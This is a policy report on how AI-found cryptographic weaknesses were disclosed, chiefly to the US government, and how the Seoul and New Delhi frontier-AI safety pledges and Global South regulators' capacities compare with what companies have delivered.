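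When a phone connects to a bank, the two use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key, which scrambles everything they send. The method is safe only while a certain mathematical problem is extremely hard to solve. Someone who finds a shortcut may be able to work out the key from a recording of the connection and read the messages. Phones rely on similar mathematics to check that a software update comes from the manufacturer.

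The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The two companies said these methods use different mathematics and do not have the same weaknesses. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their own methods.

They said they had "promptly" told the US government, then worked closely with it on what to disclose and when. The public first heard on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the country's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency's notices left out the companies' names, the algorithms and the substance of the discovery, according to YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026).

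Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. He confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and referred questions about the discoverer's identity to the NSA. The agency got this warning through an intelligence partnership, even though Britain has one of the world's leading AI testing bodies and agreements with both developers.

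At least one other company knew. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." Telling Cloudflare early made practical sense because it carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites and can upgrade many of them at once. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, publicly backed the NSA's advice, but they could have done so without knowing the secret behind it.

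It is much less clear which other governments knew. *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* (2026) reports that Germany's cyber agency urged a fast switch to quantum-safe cryptography in the same week, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published *Advances in artificial intelligence reinforce the need to prepare* (2026) on 5 December. Both came after the NSA's notice, so their timing does not show that either country had heard earlier. Canada, Australia and New Zealand may have learned through the same channels as Britain. All four share intelligence with the United States, and in June the five countries had jointly warned that AI would make hacking more dangerous, according to Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026).

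The companies' statement mentions no government except the American one, and it does not mention the EU's AI Office or any AI safety institute. Other governments may have been briefed privately, but only the United States and Britain are publicly known to have been told. There is no public evidence that the companies or the NSA told any government in Africa, Latin America or South Asia before the public notice.

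The incident-reporting duties in the EU and California probably did not require the companies to tell anyone else, because the models were unreleased and nobody had been hurt. The companies chose whom to tell first, and the US government then strongly influenced who was told next. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument from Chatham House that global coordination cannot get far while private firms hold information about what models can do, and that it may take a cross-border crisis to change this. In December the firms held that information, and it spread through an alliance much older than AI.

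### Other discoveries and staged releases

Developers publish some of their discoveries. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November the company published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which underlies some of the post-quantum standards. According to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026), it had first shown the work to a group of outside cryptographers and the US government. This research is separate from the secret discovery, but many people confused the two because they appeared so close together.

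The flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, followed a more familiar course. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers used OpenAI and Google models in audits that found two critical flaws, and that PHP released emergency fixes on 21 October. Word of the flaws leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass attacks.

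| Discovery | Did it affect systems in use? | Who heard first | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP flaws, October | Yes | PHP's maintainers, then others through a leak | A fix |
| Lattice research, November | Not in practice | Outside cryptographers and the US government | The research |
| Secret weaknesses, December | Yes, with no immediate threat | The US government | Confirmation and advice |

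Everyone could download the PHP fix at the same time, but each website stayed vulnerable until someone installed it. Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. The BBC has engineers on call who can install the fix within hours, while a clinic in Lusaka whose website depends on a contractor's monthly visit might stay exposed for weeks.

Developers also stage the release of models that are good at hacking, so that defenders can find flaws before criminals do. OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that trusted testers would get its strongest abilities first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Choosing trusted testers can have much the same effect as choosing by country. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group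 in April 2026, the eleven partners it named at the launch were all American companies or organisations.

People elsewhere still benefit when those partners fix Windows, Android or Linux, because the updates go out worldwide. They don't benefit in this way if they rely on software the partners don't use. For example, a mobile payment system that a Kenyan firm wrote for Kenyan banks gets no early check unless the firm is on the list, yet the system will face the same criminals as the partners' software once a comparable model becomes public.

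### The case for telling few

The more governments are told about a weakness in a model, the more likely it is to leak. If each had a 2 percent chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6 percent with three governments and about 98 percent with 190. A few of those governments would also want to use the weakness themselves, so some might do harm even if they kept it secret.

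The details would not have helped most countries much either, because the remedy is already public. A bank in Dhaka can install post-quantum cryptography without knowing exactly what is wrong with older cryptography. Prince told his readers to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common families of public-key methods, needs replacing.

This case gets weaker with time. In their statement, the companies pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If a rival laboratory could find the same weakness within months, secrecy gives a short head start only to those who know about the weakness.

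It also matters who decides when each country is warned. The NSA both protects American systems and spies on foreign ones, so it could, in principle, use a weakness against countries that have not yet heard of it. Nobody has produced evidence that it did so here, and it disclosed the weakness publicly while urging everyone to upgrade. But the Kenyan or Indonesian government has no way to check, and has reason to prefer that someone other than a foreign intelligence agency decide when it is told.

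### What it costs to hear last

A late warning exposes the data that people send in the meantime. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can decrypt it. A patient's HIV status from 2026 will still be sensitive in 2040, and replacing the cryptography in 2029 does not protect a copy that someone has already stored.

If a health ministry needs two years to upgrade its systems and hears about the discoveries three months after Washington, it will send three more months of records in a form that somebody may later read, even if it starts at once. The companies have not published when they made the discoveries, so outsiders cannot work out how long the actual delay was.

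For most ministries, the upgrade is a bigger problem than the delay. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish theirs in the first half of 2027. Britain aims to upgrade its most important systems by the end of 2030, and US agencies have until 2035 to finish completely. Even with a year's warning, a ministry with three security engineers could finish after all of them.

In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had already issued a general warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). But those three engineers can't tell from a general warning whether to start with cryptography, old servers or staff who click on bad links. A government that knew which algorithms were weak could have ranked these risks for them.

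Countries outside the circle also had to judge the danger from public statements that seemed to conflict. The NSA wanted an immediate acceleration, but on the same day it and two other US agencies issued a joint statement that described no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain did not change its timetable. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, and that the price of Bitcoin plunged. British officials could ask their American colleagues what the statements meant, but most governments had only the published text.

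Ordinary users may depend less on how early their own government gets access or a warning. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic, and that people who use reputable online services and automatic updates will get the improvement without doing anything. A student in Accra with a recent phone and a large email provider should benefit too. But her grandmother's old phone may have stopped receiving updates years ago, and the district hospital's records system will change only when somebody pays for it.

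## What developers have promised and what they have done

Anthropic and OpenAI took their cryptographic discoveries to the US government first. The main safety pledge that both companies have signed, the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments from a May 2024 summit in Seoul, also puts a developer's own government ahead of others. In February 2026, several of the same companies made a second set of voluntary promises in New Delhi, this time with users in the Global South in mind.

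### What the Seoul pledge offers other governments

Sixteen organisations signed at first, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's written plan for severe risks. It should explain which dangers the company looks for, how much risk it considers intolerable and what it will do if a model reaches that level.

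*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) lets each company that signs the pledge choose its own risk thresholds. In the extreme, signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds. This promise would help people in Accra as much as people in California, even if Ghana had no capacity to regulate AI.

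The promises about sharing information are narrower. Companies should take advice on thresholds from their "home governments" (those of the countries where they have their headquarters), consider those governments' test results and give them details too sensitive to publish, in each case "as appropriate". The original signatories had their headquarters in the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. The pledge therefore gave South Korea and the Emirates, two AI middle powers outside the West, a claim to this cooperation from their own companies, but gave none to Kenya, Brazil or Indonesia, where no original signatory had its headquarters.

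A company could still share more than this. The pledge mentions home governments as one example of "trusted actors", so OpenAI could send its test results to the Kenyan government without breaking any promise. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) addresses disclosure at that early stage. The pledge also asks companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing risks, so a company could keep that promise by stating that no outsiders do.

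Signatories should also consider the context in which people use a model, which could in principle include a hospital in Nairobi. But their frameworks only have to cover severe risks. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, AI sabotage, loss of control and harmful manipulation as the risks its framework assesses, and says the company studies discrimination, child safety and elections separately. A chatbot that gives one child at a time the wrong dose of malaria medicine would probably not cross any company's threshold for severe risk.

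### How many companies published a framework

More organisations joined until February 2025, bringing the total to twenty, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty had not published a framework by November 2025, nine months after the deadline. All three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) were among the eight.

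The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the latest independent scoring and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. It covers nine companies, seven of which had signed in Seoul. A panel of outside experts graded each company's safety framework.

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Framework by June 2026 | Grade for framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Published, mostly in operation | B- |
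| OpenAI | Yes | Published, partly in operation | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Published, partly in operation | C |
| Meta | Yes | Published, mostly in operation | C- |
| xAI | Yes | Published, partly in operation | D |
| Z.ai | Yes | Not published | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | Not published | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | Not published | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | Not published | F |

Mistral and Z.ai were about sixteen months late with the frameworks they promised in Seoul. Mistral has also signed the EU's code of practice, which requires developers of the largest models to give a framework to the AI Office. If Mistral has such a model, the AI Office may hold a framework that people outside the EU can't read. Z.ai's chief executive has signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, but the company hasn't published its framework,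 which is a much more modest commitment.

Anthropic's claim that its framework is mostly in operation comes from its own survey answers, and the Future of Life Institute says it could not independently verify what companies told it. The institute also campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and one of the index's indicators rewards support for the superintelligence statement, which the institute organised. The grades therefore partly reflect the views of an interested party, although outside experts assigned them. It is easier to check whether a company has published a framework.

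### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company can publish a framework that commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It recorded the passage behind each score so that outsiders could check the judgements.

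Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so the field's youth is not the reason for much of the shortfall. But the criteria are demanding for such a new industry, and the scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly.

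Vague wording matters most to readers who cannot ask the company what it meant. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" attached to decisions as important as pausing development, and several companies measured their risks relative to those of competitors. Suppose a framework says that a company "may consider" delaying a model that could help someone attack a power grid. The company could find that danger, briefly consider a delay, release the model and still have followed its framework. An official in Lusaka who had read the document could not have predicted the decision.

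### The promise to stop

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approaches their red lines. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

The Seoul pledge makes no exception for what competitors do, but it lets a company's approach "evolve" if the company explains the change publicly. A company could cite this clause to defend a change it had made openly. The better reading is that the promise not to deploy an intolerably dangerous model shouldn't depend on other companies, because a threshold that moves whenever a competitor crosses it does not limit the risk to the public. Compliance with the requirement to explain changes has also been mixed. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification.

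Companies have a serious reason for the change. If one careful developer stops while three others continue, a company that takes fewer precautions may build the dangerous model anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a coordinated slowdown, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But these offers depend on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together under terms that each can verify. Countries without a frontier developer have no part in such an agreement, although they would share the consequences if it failed.

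### Promises to share tests and warnings

Companies have also been slow to give governments access to their models. At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the British institute that access. The joint American and British tests came later in 2024, after Anthropic and OpenAI had signed specific agreements. Britain had to wait for the promised access even though it has one of the best testing bodies in the world.

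Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have separately agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the forum said its members had done so, but it did not say which companies had shared what. The Future of Life Institute records that OpenAI had no written company policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents. Laws in California and the EU require some of these reports anyway, but a regulator in Ghana has no such law or company promise to rely on.

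### What companies promised in New Delhi

By 2026 the summits had moved away from safety. Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* describes a shift from the existential risks discussed at Bletchley to the spread of AI and its use for development. India hosted the first of the summits to be held in the Global South, and DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) says safety was not one of that summit's core themes.

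India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026, as IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) reports. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) names eleven participants: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere, and the Indian organisations Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. The list does not include xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer.

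The first pledge is to study how people use AI in the real economy and to publish anonymised, aggregated findings by the next summit. Switzerland will host that summit in Geneva in 2027, so the deadline has not passed yet. India's technology ministry wanted evidence about jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

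The second pledge is to strengthen testing across languages, cultures and real-world uses. Companies and governments are to work together on datasets, tests and expertise for under-represented languages. The ministry said participants would keep "flexibility" in choosing tools and methods.

Readers disagree about how firm this second promise is. Bhatia and colleagues describe it as a clear but non-binding requirement to test models in many languages. The Frontier Model Forum says the signatories "recognize the need" to develop such tests, which is much weaker because a company can recognise a need without testing anything.

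Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls the two pledges "safety commitments", but they contain little about what happens when a model is unsafe. In the published descriptions, neither pledge names a verifier, gives a regulator access to a model or sets a minimum number of languages. Only the first has a deadline. Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) notes that the announcement included no measure of success or arrangement for oversight.

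A company could meet the New Delhi pledge's commitment to strengthen testing without acting on the results. For example, if it tested its chatbot on 500 medical questions in Hausa and found that 90 of the answers were dangerous, it could still release the chatbot unchanged in Kano, without publishing the result or telling a Nigerian official.

Signatories are expected to report their progress through channels such as the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary scheme that grew out of the G7. Companies fill in a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, reports that arrived by 1 September 2026 will feed into its next review. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each submitted a report by June, but Meta had not. Brookings found that the framework's flexible format makes answers hard to compare and called for stronger verification.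 For example, a company that wrote "we are expanding our multilingual testing" would meet the form's requirements without disclosing whether its model works in Amharic.

### Work that began before the pledge

Some signatories were already doing what they later promised. Anthropic's *India Brief* is the kind of publication the first pledge describes. It draws on about one million conversations with Claude from around the world and reports that India accounts for 5.8 percent of use, second to the United States. But the conversations date from November 2025, three months before the summit, and the data came from the fourth report in an existing series.

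Microsoft had also started earlier. Its AI Diffusion Reports track the spread of AI by country. Two days before the pledge, *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* (Smith and Crampton, 2026) cited the latest report's finding that use in the Global North was roughly twice that in the Global South. Microsoft is also contributing to a Global AI Adoption Index that the World Bank is developing, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft’s $50B Plan to Close the Global AI Divide*. In September 2025, OpenAI had published a large study of how people use ChatGPT, and in November it released IndQA, a test of how well models handle Indian languages and culture.

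These publications are useful no matter when they began, and a pledge can help by making it embarrassing for companies to stop publishing. But the publications are weak evidence that the New Delhi pledge changed what companies do. Better evidence would be a company's first report, or test results for languages it had not tested before.

Usage data is also less informative for countries that account for little of the usage. In a sample of one million conversations, about 58,000 come from India, enough to break down by occupation or task. A country with 0.1 percent of use would have 1,000. If one in a hundred of those concerned medicine, there would be only ten, too few for reliable statistics and perhaps too few to publish without exposing individual users. Unless companies drew larger samples for them, the countries with the least information about how their people use AI would therefore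 gain little from this kind of report.

The two pledges would be most useful to a regulator together. If a company reported that Kenyans asked its chatbot 50,000 questions in Swahili about medicines each month, and a good test found dangerous advice in 2 percent of answers, officials could estimate that the chatbot gave about 1,000 dangerous answers a month. Incident records based on news reports cannot provide such an estimate. Neither pledge requires data that detailed, and figures for total use by country and occupation would not be enough to make the estimate.

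Work on languages is harder to judge, because greater fluency does not by itself make a model safer, as GPT-4o mini's answers in Yoruba showed. Anthropic arranged locally relevant evaluations with the Indian organisations Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI, according to The Asia Group. The Decoder reports that Anthropic is also improving its models in ten Indian languages. Cohere's research arm launched open-weight models covering more than 70 languages, and Sarvam AI launched models for 22 Indian languages.

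Microsoft's Samiksha project comes closer to what users need. According to Bhatia and colleagues, Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project built the project's tests with Indian community health workers. The workers know which terms people use for their symptoms and how long an answer people will read.

In July 2026, five months after the pledge, the Frontier Model Forum reported that most multilingual safety tests still covered 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. For testing weapons and cyberattack risks, it suggested three tiers: full testing for high-priority languages, basic testing for others, and a minimum safety standard for low-resource languages. This would make the pledge more concrete, since Nigerians could ask which tier Yoruba was in and why. But one suggested criterion for the top tier is how many resources a language already has, which would favour languages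 that developers already serve well.

### Help with oversight and help with sales

Companies also make promises to individual governments. Some of these promises help officials examine AI, while others mainly help people use or buy it. One way to distinguish them is whether the help would still be useful if the government were investigating the company that provided it. A data centre would be of little use, but a set of medical questions in Twi would be very useful because the health ministry keeps it and can put the questions to any model.

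Agreements on oversight are less common in lower-income countries than in rich ones. Anthropic has agreements in the United States and Britain, and it signed a memorandum with Japan's AI Safety Institute in October 2025. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the New Delhi summit that the company hoped to work with India on testing models for safety and security, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic seeks deeper AI cooperation with India*. His statement did not give Indian officials access to anything. xAI gave three governments assurances about safeguards for its chatbot, Grok, only after they had blocked it.

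Developers are putting the most money into adoption. Microsoft says it is on course to spend $50 billion by the end of the decade to bring AI to the Global South. In India alone, it is investing $17.5 billion, much of it in cloud computing, and is working with the labour ministry to put AI into public services. At the summit, Google announced $30 million in grants for AI in government, and OpenAI said it would work with leading Indian institutes to train 100,000 developers and students. India is an attractive market, where 100 million people use ChatGPT each week, according to The Decoder.

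These programmes may do a great deal of good. Reliable connections and useful diagnostic tools help nurses, and a student trained by OpenAI may later work for a regulator. But cloud regions and coding courses do not give officials the right to see a company's test results.

Some support serves both purposes. LINGUA Africa is a $5.5 million funding call for language data and models, led by the Masakhane African Languages Hub with Microsoft and the Gates Foundation and supported by the British government. The fund is about 0.01 percent of the size of Microsoft's $50 billion plan. A company can use good Hausa data to sell a better product, and a university can use the same data to find faults in that product if the licence allows it.

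Bhatia and colleagues point out that independent testing is also limited because a company that runs its own access programme chooses who evaluates it. A linguist in Kampala who published embarrassing results might not be invited back. Bhatia and colleagues want companies to publish their own test results regularly and to promise not to threaten good-faith researchers with legal action, a promise some software companies already make to people who look for security flaws. This promise would require little of companies and would help researchers whom no company had selected.

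An office opened for commercial reasons can also help a regulator. Anthropic's office in Bengaluru gives Indian authorities an address and local staff to contact, which the consumer agency in the malaria case did not have. A company that has invested heavily in a data centre has more to lose from a dispute, because it cannot easily move the data centre abroad, but a minister who has just celebrated the investment may be reluctant to start a dispute.

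### Do pledges become rules?

The frameworks from Seoul are the best evidence that voluntary promises can turn into standards. The EU's code of practice and California's law now both call for them. California can also fine companies that break their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. Early frameworks gave legislators examples to work from and made it harder for companies to argue that writing one was impractical.

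Legislation also influenced the companies' voluntary commitments. The EU had settled the text of its AI Act before the Seoul summit, and the Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or expanded their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The prospect of enforcement probably improved the frameworks more than the original promise did. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul pledge in 2024 as a step towards international governance, but Tech Monitor quotes him as saying it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

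Voluntary pledges can also give governments a reason not to discuss binding laws. When Computer Weekly asked the British government in 2024 whether voluntary promises were enough and when it would seek mandatory ones, a spokesperson answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

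The New Delhi pledges coincided with a broader preference for light regulation. The summit's declaration, which 89 countries and international organisations endorsed, relies on voluntary cooperation. That same week, India and the United States committed to regulation that puts growth ahead of restriction, according to The Asia Group. A minister who doesn't want to regulate can now cite the companies' pledges, although the pledges did not cause that agreement and India might have chosen the same course without them.

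So far, pledges have become rules mainly where a government already had the leverage to write them into law. California's law took effect about nineteen months after the Seoul summit. Nineteen months after the New Delhi summit will be September 2027, so it is too early to dismiss the language pledge. But no legislature has yet made that pledge a legal duty, and the users it is meant to help live mostly in countries with little power to impose one. A government could start with its own purchases, for example by refusing to buy a health chatbot until the seller provides test results in the languages its patients speak.

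The record in December 2026 varies greatly from one promise to another:

| Promise | Who benefits | Deadline | Who checks | Evidence of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Anyone who can read it | February 2025 | Outside researchers; regulators where law requires a framework | 12 of 20 signatories by November 2025 |
| Stop if risks stay above the company's thresholds (Seoul) | Everyone | None | The company | Four leading developers have weakened their own promises to pause |
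| Share sensitive details with trusted actors (Seoul) | Mainly home governments | None | Nobody | Some testing by the US and British institutes |
| Publish aggregated data on use (New Delhi) | Mainly policymakers concerned with jobs and skills | Geneva summit, 2027 | Nobody; companies report on themselves | Reports from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, in work that predates the pledge |
| Strengthen testing across languages (New Delhi) | Speakers of under-represented languages | None | Nobody; companies report on themselves | Several projects, but no common measure of progress |
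| Work with India on safety testing (Anthropic) | Indian officials and users | None | Nobody | A stated hope in February 2026 |
| Spend $50 billion in the Global South (Microsoft) | AI users and Microsoft's own business | End of the decade | Microsoft | On course, by the company's account |

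## What support regulators and researchers need, and what is on offer

A health ministry that asks a seller for test results in its patients' languages needs someone who can judge the quality of the tests. Several organisations have tried to find out what governments and researchers lack for this work, but they have mostly asked researchers and auditors, not regulators.

### Where the evidence of need comes from

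*Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a February 2026 brief by Dias for the Partnership on AI, gives the most detailed account. The Partnership is a non-profit that brings together technology companies, universities and campaign groups. Dias interviewed 20 people who assess AI systems in East and Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa. They came from civil society groups, universities and firms that sell such assessments. Dias also consulted a working group that included staff of Microsoft, Mastercard and the UK AI Security Institute.

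The brief doesn't report how many interviewees held each view, so it is better evidence that the needs exist than of how they rank. The needs it lists also depend on who was interviewed, since someone who tests models is likely to notice the price of computing power, while a consumer agency with forty staff might first need a lawyer. Two people from Eticas, whose foundation published the count of AI audits in the Global South, also contributed to the brief, so the two sources are not fully independent where they agree.

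In UN talks in January 2026, the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, complained of too little digital infrastructure, connectivity and skill, according to a May 2026 brief from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. Countries need these things to use AI, but a ministry that had all three could still be unable to question a developer.

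Dias cites a 2024 survey by a UN advisory body of seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 took part in none. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) cites a finding that only 26.8 percent of the states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* lists Kenya, Ghana, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa as the few African states with meaningful activity. A government may be inactive because it lacks money, staff or interest, and these counts don't show which.

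UNESCO's readiness assessments look at a country's laws, institutions and skills as a whole. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want the follow-up to each assessment to include an audit of an AI system already in use, which would show officials what they lack in practice. For example, an auditor might ask for a welfare system's error rates and find that nobody has ever calculated them. That would identify a more specific need than "more skills".

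### What is missing

**Legal power.** Most developing countries have no law that requires anyone to test AI, Dias reports, and some existing laws make testing harder. The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act stops American companies from giving foreign authorities people's private communications, even anonymised, unless the authorities' country has a suitable agreement with the United States. If the Act covers chatbot conversations, the agency in the malaria case could get the father's conversation from him, but could not easily read other parents' conversations to see whether the error recurred.

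Local privacy law can also be an obstacle. AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, wanted to test AI safety without breaking Kenya's data protection law or other countries' rules on keeping data within their borders. It resorted to federated learning, which trains a model on data that stay on local devices, and to blockchain cryptography. Both are difficult and expensive, and Dias thinks anonymising the data could have protected people equally well for a fraction of the cost. This is optimistic for medical records, since a rare illness and the name of a village may be enough to identify a patient. Researchers need clear rules on when they may use such data, but that does not require weaker privacy law.

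**Information.** The right test often doesn't exist. A widely used test of bias in chatbots covers race, religion, disability and several other characteristics, but not caste. To adapt it for India, evaluators had to:

- check the questions by hand, and remove, change or add some
- ask people whether the questions made sense in India
- translate them into seven languages, and have translators check the results
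- design new ways to score the answers

The Indian group Tattle Civic Tech brought together social workers, journalists, researchers and people affected by abuse to write more than 1,000 Hindi prompts about hate speech and sex crimes. Such work is slow, but a regulator can reuse the finished prompts on the next model.

Dias compares the 2025 budgets of four AI safety institutes with the first sums that India and Brazil set aside for AI trust and safety.

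| Jurisdiction | Budget or initial allocation |
|---|---|
| United States | $82 million |
| United Kingdom | $65 million |
| European Union | $51 million |
| Canada | $36.5 million |
| Brazil | About $7 million |
| India | About $2 million |

The two kinds of figure are only roughly comparable. They also conflict with Galdon Clavell and Magaard's estimate that the average safety institute has $10 million. At that average, the international network's eleven members would have a total of $110 million, but these four institutes alone had more than $230 million. The estimate may be for a typical small institute, or for an earlier year.

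Many of Dias's interviewees described a major shortage of computing power. Renting graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, costs about $500 to $64,000 a month on Google's cloud service. But an agency that tests a commercial chatbot through an API needs very little computing power of its own, because the chatbot runs on the developer's servers. The shortage matters more to researchers who want to run open-weight models or their own AI grader. For an agency, losing staff is probably the bigger problem, since skilled people often leave for better pay in richer countries.

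**Leverage.** The United States threatened tariffs over the EU's rules for AI companies. Dias expects that a developing country making similar demands would face similar pressure and be less able to withstand it, especially if it depends on foreign aid. Indonesia and Nigeria have still acted against foreign technology companies, but both have very large populations, and neither demanded that a company open its models to testing.

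### Money, skills or political will?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the lack of oversight is fundamentally a funding problem. They say people train as auditors when there is paid work, which exists only when somebody with influence requires an audit and pays for it. They estimate that funding dedicated to AI in development totals $350 million to $600 million a year, most of it from about a dozen institutions. To their knowledge, none of these institutions makes independent evaluation a binding condition of its funding.

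They want each funder to add such a condition to its grants and loans and to include the cost in the project's budget. The contract would set the terms of publication before anyone knew the results. Funders would also pay for tests that work on any company's model, so that one audit makes the next cheaper.

Their best historical evidence comes from medicine. In 2005 medical journal editors began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, and registrations on the main American site tripled within two years. Among large publicly funded heart trials, the share reporting a positive result fell from 57 percent before registration became mandatory to 8 percent afterwards. A condition can evidently change behaviour quickly, but medical researchers already knew how to run trials, so this is weak evidence that demand creates skills where few people have them. A closer parallel is the Equator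 Principles of 2003, under which banks began requiring borrowers to assess the environmental and social effects of large projects. Galdon Clavell and Magaard credit the rule with building new professions across the developing world.

The cases in their paper support part of the argument. One is Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient may be about to deteriorate. The Inter-American Development Bank paid Eticas to audit it, and the developer supplied 2,874 hospital records. Among patients aged 18 to 39, the system's warnings were correct for 67.9 percent of the men it flagged and 39.3 percent of the women. It was also most likely to underestimate the danger for younger women. The auditors recommended warning hospital staff about this, and the bank published the report.

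A funder got a useful audit in Brazil by hiring Eticas, which says its engagements are inexpensive because several hundred earlier audits and assessments taught it where to look. The case shows that a funder can pay for skilled evaluators, but not that much of their skill stays in Brazil afterward. Galdon Clavell and Magaard accept that evaluators should live and work where the systems operate, which would take steady local work rather than one contract at a time.

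In other cases money was not the main obstacle.

| Case | What the evaluators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Laura, Brazil | Money, skill and data | Nothing essential |
| Child-welfare model, Latin America | Money, skill and data | Power to make the client publish |
| Welfare system in Telangana, India | Money and skill | A right to see the system |
| AICE Africa, Kenya | Skill | Workable rules on data |

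A funder's contract could have secured publication of the child-welfare audit. Such a contract could have helped in Telangana only if the funder had also been paying for the welfare system. Otherwise, Amnesty International would have needed a legal right to examine the system.

The paper also gives a second answer. Its abstract calls the problem one of funding, not capacity, while a later section calls state capacity the "binding constraint" and weak institutions the hardest problem. Both claims can be true at different stages. Funding can pay for an audit of a landslide warning system, but a warning saves lives only if the state can get it to the village and move people out. Similarly, an audit of a chatbot protects patients only if an official has the authority to act on it.

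*Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) identifies expertise as the main need. It describes a shortage of research on how AI risks would appear in particular African countries, and says governments cannot write well-founded rules without that research. Dias says political will is also needed, because a government dealing with hunger or ethnic violence will not make AI testing its top priority. At a February 2026 event reported by Digital Watch, Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant blamed incentives, saying "there is no penalty of not being safe".

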